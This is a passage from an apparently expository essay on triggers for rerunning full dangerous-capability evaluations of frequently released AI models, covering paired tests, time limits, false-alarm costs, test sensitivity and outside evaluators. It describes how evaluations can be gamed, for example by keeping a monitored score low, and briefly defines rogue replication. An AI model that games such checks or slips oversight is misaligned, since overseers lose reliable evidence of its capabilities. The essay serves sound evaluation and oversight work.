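| A paired test against the baseline at every release | A gain of more than 2 points, with four runs of each model | Developers already use preset gains; the 2-point figure is a calculation from assumed costs |
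| A running total of change since the baseline | The CUSUM chart passes its limit | Common in industry, but not in any published AI policy |
| A limit on elapsed time | Five releases, or 80 days | Developers already use time limits; the length follows from the alert-level formula |
| A change in tools, access or training | A web browser, customer fine-tuning or extra training on laboratory work | OpenAI's framework covers some of these changes |

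The paired test is meant to catch jumps. In the example, it would flag the second release about half the time and the third about 84% of the time. The running total catches smaller gains that last. A lasting one-point gain would have only about an 18% chance of exceeding the 2-point cutoff at each release, but it would push the running total over its limit at about the fifth release.

Developers already use versions of the first and third triggers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practices at leading AI companies, many developers may set a performance gain or a time period that triggers a more thorough assessment, regardless of how far the model seems from a threshold. The time period matters because the monitored test can miss a gain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving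 rapidly* that capabilities relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The alert-level formula also gives the time limit. After subtracting 3 points for weak elicitation, the developer has 7 points between the baseline's 50% and the threshold. At one point per release, the score would reach the threshold in seven releases. Two of those come out during the lead time, so the next full evaluation has to start by the fifth release, within about 80 days. If the score grows twice as fast, the evaluation has to start within 24 days. A developer whose baseline scored only 30% would have 25 releases, or more than a year, before it had to start. A shorter limit would still be wise in case growth speeds up.

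The fourth trigger covers changes whose effect a fixed test may not show. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a new ability, such as computer use or extended reasoning, may need its own assessment even if the model scores lower on traditional benchmarks. It also notes that some commercially valuable features, such as a longer context, may add little to what an attacker could already do. The developer could therefore list in advance which dangers each type of change affects, and repeat the full evaluation only for those dangers. For example, extra training on laboratory work would trigger new biology tests but not necessarily new hacking tests.

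The check at each release can draw on more than one test. For a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests over 10 business days. This check was lighter than a full evaluation, but it took almost as long as the 16 days between OpenAI's releases.

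Whatever the trigger, the baseline should move only after a full evaluation. In the example, if the alarm comes at the fourth release and that release scores below the threshold in the full evaluation, the new baseline is 54%. By the same calculation, the next full evaluation has to start one release later, before the first one has finished.

The developer can then either hold back new releases until each evaluation is complete or put the safeguards for the next level in place before any test requires them. Adding the safeguards early also avoids arguments about whether a model is just above or just below the threshold. Once the safeguards are working, the developer can stop monitoring that threshold and set an alert level for the next one.

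### Misses, false alarms and their costs

A lower cutoff for the paired test catches more real gains but leads to more needless full evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may deliberately assess too many models to avoid misses. How many is too many depends on the costs. If *p* is the probability, given the test result, that a release needs a full evaluation, the developer should run one when

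*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a needless evaluation

For example, if a miss costs 100 times as much, the developer should run the full evaluation whenever *p* is above about 1%.

To calculate a false-alarm rate from this, suppose that one release in ten has gained 5 points since the baseline, enough to need a full evaluation, and that the others have not changed. The run-to-run standard deviation is again 1.5 points.

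| Cost of a miss, compared with a needless evaluation | Runs of each model | Flag gains above | False-alarm rate | Chance of catching a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 | 3.5 points | 5% | 76% |
| 20 times | 1 | 1.8 points | 20% | 94% |
| 100 times | 1 | 0.3 points | 44% | 99% |
| 100 times | 4 | 2.0 points | 3% | 99.8% |

Under these assumptions, the conventional 5% false-alarm rate makes sense only if missing the gain is about three times as bad as running a needless full evaluation. A ratio of three seems far too low for a capability that could help someone make a biological weapon. But a developer that sets the ratio at 100 and runs each model once would send almost half of its unchanged releases to a full evaluation. Running each model four times prevents most of these false alarms, so extra runs of the cheap test are worthwhile when the full evaluation is expensive.

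The harm from a needless or missed evaluation is hard to estimate. A needless evaluation takes experts' time and may delay a release. The harm from a missed evaluation depends on how long the model stays available without the right safeguards, so a short time limit makes each miss less serious. The chance that a release needs a full evaluation also rises with each release since the last full evaluation, which is a reason to lower the cutoff over time.

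### What happens when tests are less sensitive

The calculations so far assume that the test works equally well at every level of ability. Bova and colleagues modelled what happens when it does not. Their model of dangerous-capability testing rests on four main assumptions:

- All tests fit on a single scale of danger.
- At each point on the scale, the tests have a certain sensitivity, *k*, the rate at which they detect that a model has reached that level.
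- The developer's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects.
- A model always fails tests above its true level, so the tests never overstate the danger.

The estimate is therefore always a lower bound. If the sensitivity, *k*, is the same everywhere, the estimate soon settles at an average of 1/*k* below the true level. The developer then underestimates the danger by an average of half a unit when *k* is 2, and two units when *k* is 0.5.

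In the main example, danger rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. When the tests detect that danger has crossed the threshold, the more sensitive set does so 0.5 steps after the crossing on average, and the less sensitive set 1.5 steps after. The less sensitive set misses the crossing just under 10% of the time.

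Bova and colleagues then sharply reduced the sensitivity of both sets above level 6 to simulate a lack of resources for writing harder tests. The weaker set missed the crossing 40% of the time and the better set about 10%. When they also moved the threshold above level 6, both sets missed the crossing more than 80% of the time.

Putting most of the effort into tests above the threshold also worked poorly. The developer badly underestimated the danger as the model approached the threshold, and detected the crossing about one step later than with evenly spread tests. Bova and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget should cover both tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe danger. They also find that a developer that starts late has to spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting the danger.

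A developer who uses an alert level needs a monitored test that works well from the baseline to some distance past the threshold. If the test becomes less sensitive as the model approaches the threshold, the detection delay grows while the margin for delay shrinks, and an alert level based on the earlier delay will be too high.

The model is better for comparing testing strategies than for setting exact numbers. Bova and colleagues call their assumptions relatively strong and unlikely to hold in practice, and they found it difficult to work out sensitivities from real evaluations. The model has no false alarms, so it can't help a developer choose a false-alarm rate. It also assumes that an AI model that has passed a test will keep passing it, but agents often succeed in one run and fail in the next.

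### Running the full evaluation every time

A developer could repeat the full evaluation at every release instead of setting triggers. It would not have to estimate growth or detection delays, and it would catch a gain in any area the tests cover.

Frequent releases leave little time for close testing. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers can finish mostly automated comparisons within days. Closer study of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the testers find something worrying. At one release every 16 days, they would barely finish one model before the next arrived. The most realistic tests, in which novices work through a simulated threat with and without the model's help, need so many resources that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for each model.

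The best compromise is probably to run every automated dangerous-capability test at every release and use triggers only to decide when to bring in experts. As developers automate more of the full evaluation, they will rely less on triggers.

### Arguing in advance that more progress is safe

A developer can also argue, before the next releases exist, that a stated amount of further progress would be safe. METR made such an argument in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two dangers it considered were AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and rogue replication, in which an AI system gets and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people.

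METR first checked that the model was on trend. Its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR then resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates. It started the projections 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, it took the time horizon that only 2.5% of the resampled projections exceeded.

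This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR believed that most other extrapolations would stay below 20 hours. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would not be enough for either danger, because a model would still fail about half of the tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and agents had usually done worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. METR therefore concluded that six more months of progress on the same trend carried a low risk from these two dangers.

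At one release every 16 days, such an argument would cover about 11 releases, but it depends on conditions that the developer has to keep checking. METR could not rule out a break in the trend from a new algorithm or a very large increase in computing power. Another trend, AISI's for hacking tasks, did break in 2026. METR had also been making such forecasts for only about eight months, and it relied on statements from OpenAI that it had not verified, for example that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

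METR also changed how it described the progress its argument covered. After testing GPT-5, it had called further "incremental" development low-risk, and defined "incremental" as a gain no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. That definition is circular, because finding out whether the argument applies to the next model requires measuring that model's capabilities. METR decided to use inputs such as calendar time and computing power instead, since a developer can check whether six months have passed without running any test.

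Forward-looking arguments and triggers work best together. A forward-looking argument can justify the length of the time limit, and a quick test at every release can show when progress has departed from the trend and the argument no longer holds.

A forecast can also be a reason to act early. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic declared it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. An alert level likewise leads a developer to act on where its models are heading.

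### Objections to triggers

The first objection is that this would cost too much. If capability grows by one point per release, the paired test in the example would call for about ten full evaluations a year. That is a lot, but less than half of the 23 needed to evaluate every release. The number is high partly because the example starts so close to the threshold. A developer with a baseline of 30% could use a much higher cutoff, and so run fewer full evaluations.

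Choosing questions better may reduce the cost of the regular checks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. These benchmarks measure behaviour such as refusals and truthfulness. Long agent tasks are noisier, and ten would be too few to detect a gain of one or two points. The method also doesn't reduce the expert time that makes full evaluations expensive.

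A second worry is that people will ignore the alarms, especially just before a launch. Bova and colleagues describe how a team under a tight deadline can dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then try to justify the dismissal, even adding new tests to do so.

A developer can make the full evaluation start automatically when the trigger is met, and require a written reason from someone not responsible for the launch to cancel it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most leading developers already keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models. Some also write down their methods and scoring rules before they test. The Forum cautions that a fixed plan can have drawbacks, because testers often discover problems with an evaluation only while running it. A developer could therefore let testers correct the evaluation while keeping the trigger fixed.

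Third, if a test decides when a full evaluation is due, the developer has a reason to keep the model's score on it low. The developer might remove material related to the test from the training data, so that the score stays low while the model improves at similar tasks. A team can produce the same effect unintentionally by keeping whichever training changes avoid alarms. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which covers tests of harmful behaviour, notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

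Several parts of the procedure limit this problem. The time limit and the triggers for new tools and training do not depend on the score. The developer can keep some tasks away from the training teams, and the full evaluation can use different tests from those in the regular check. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests more thorough testing after an unexpectedly low score.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers choose the numbers themselves. If the developer in the example assumed growth of half a point per release and only one point for weak elicitation, its alert level would rise from 51% to 55%, even after allowing for slower detection. Publishing the numbers would help, because outsiders could compare the assumed growth with actual growth over the next few releases. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind any safety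 plan based on evaluations. For an alert level, these are the threshold, the growth per release, the two delays and the elicitation allowance.

Outside evaluators can check numbers that a company will not publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company try to verify or disprove its safety claims. They could test the claim that a release is below the alert level. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

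A second opinion is useful because an outside evaluator may disagree with a company about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Setting a warning threshold well below the point of danger gives a company and its evaluators time to settle such a disagreement while the risk is still low.

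Outside review also has limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of such evaluations and the independence of the evaluators. METR warned against treating its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

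Legislation could take some of these choices away from developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. Amodei runs Anthropic, which the law would bind. A maximum time between full evaluations would be the easiest of the four triggers to write into such a law, because a regulator could enforce it without agreeing with the developer about how to measure capability.
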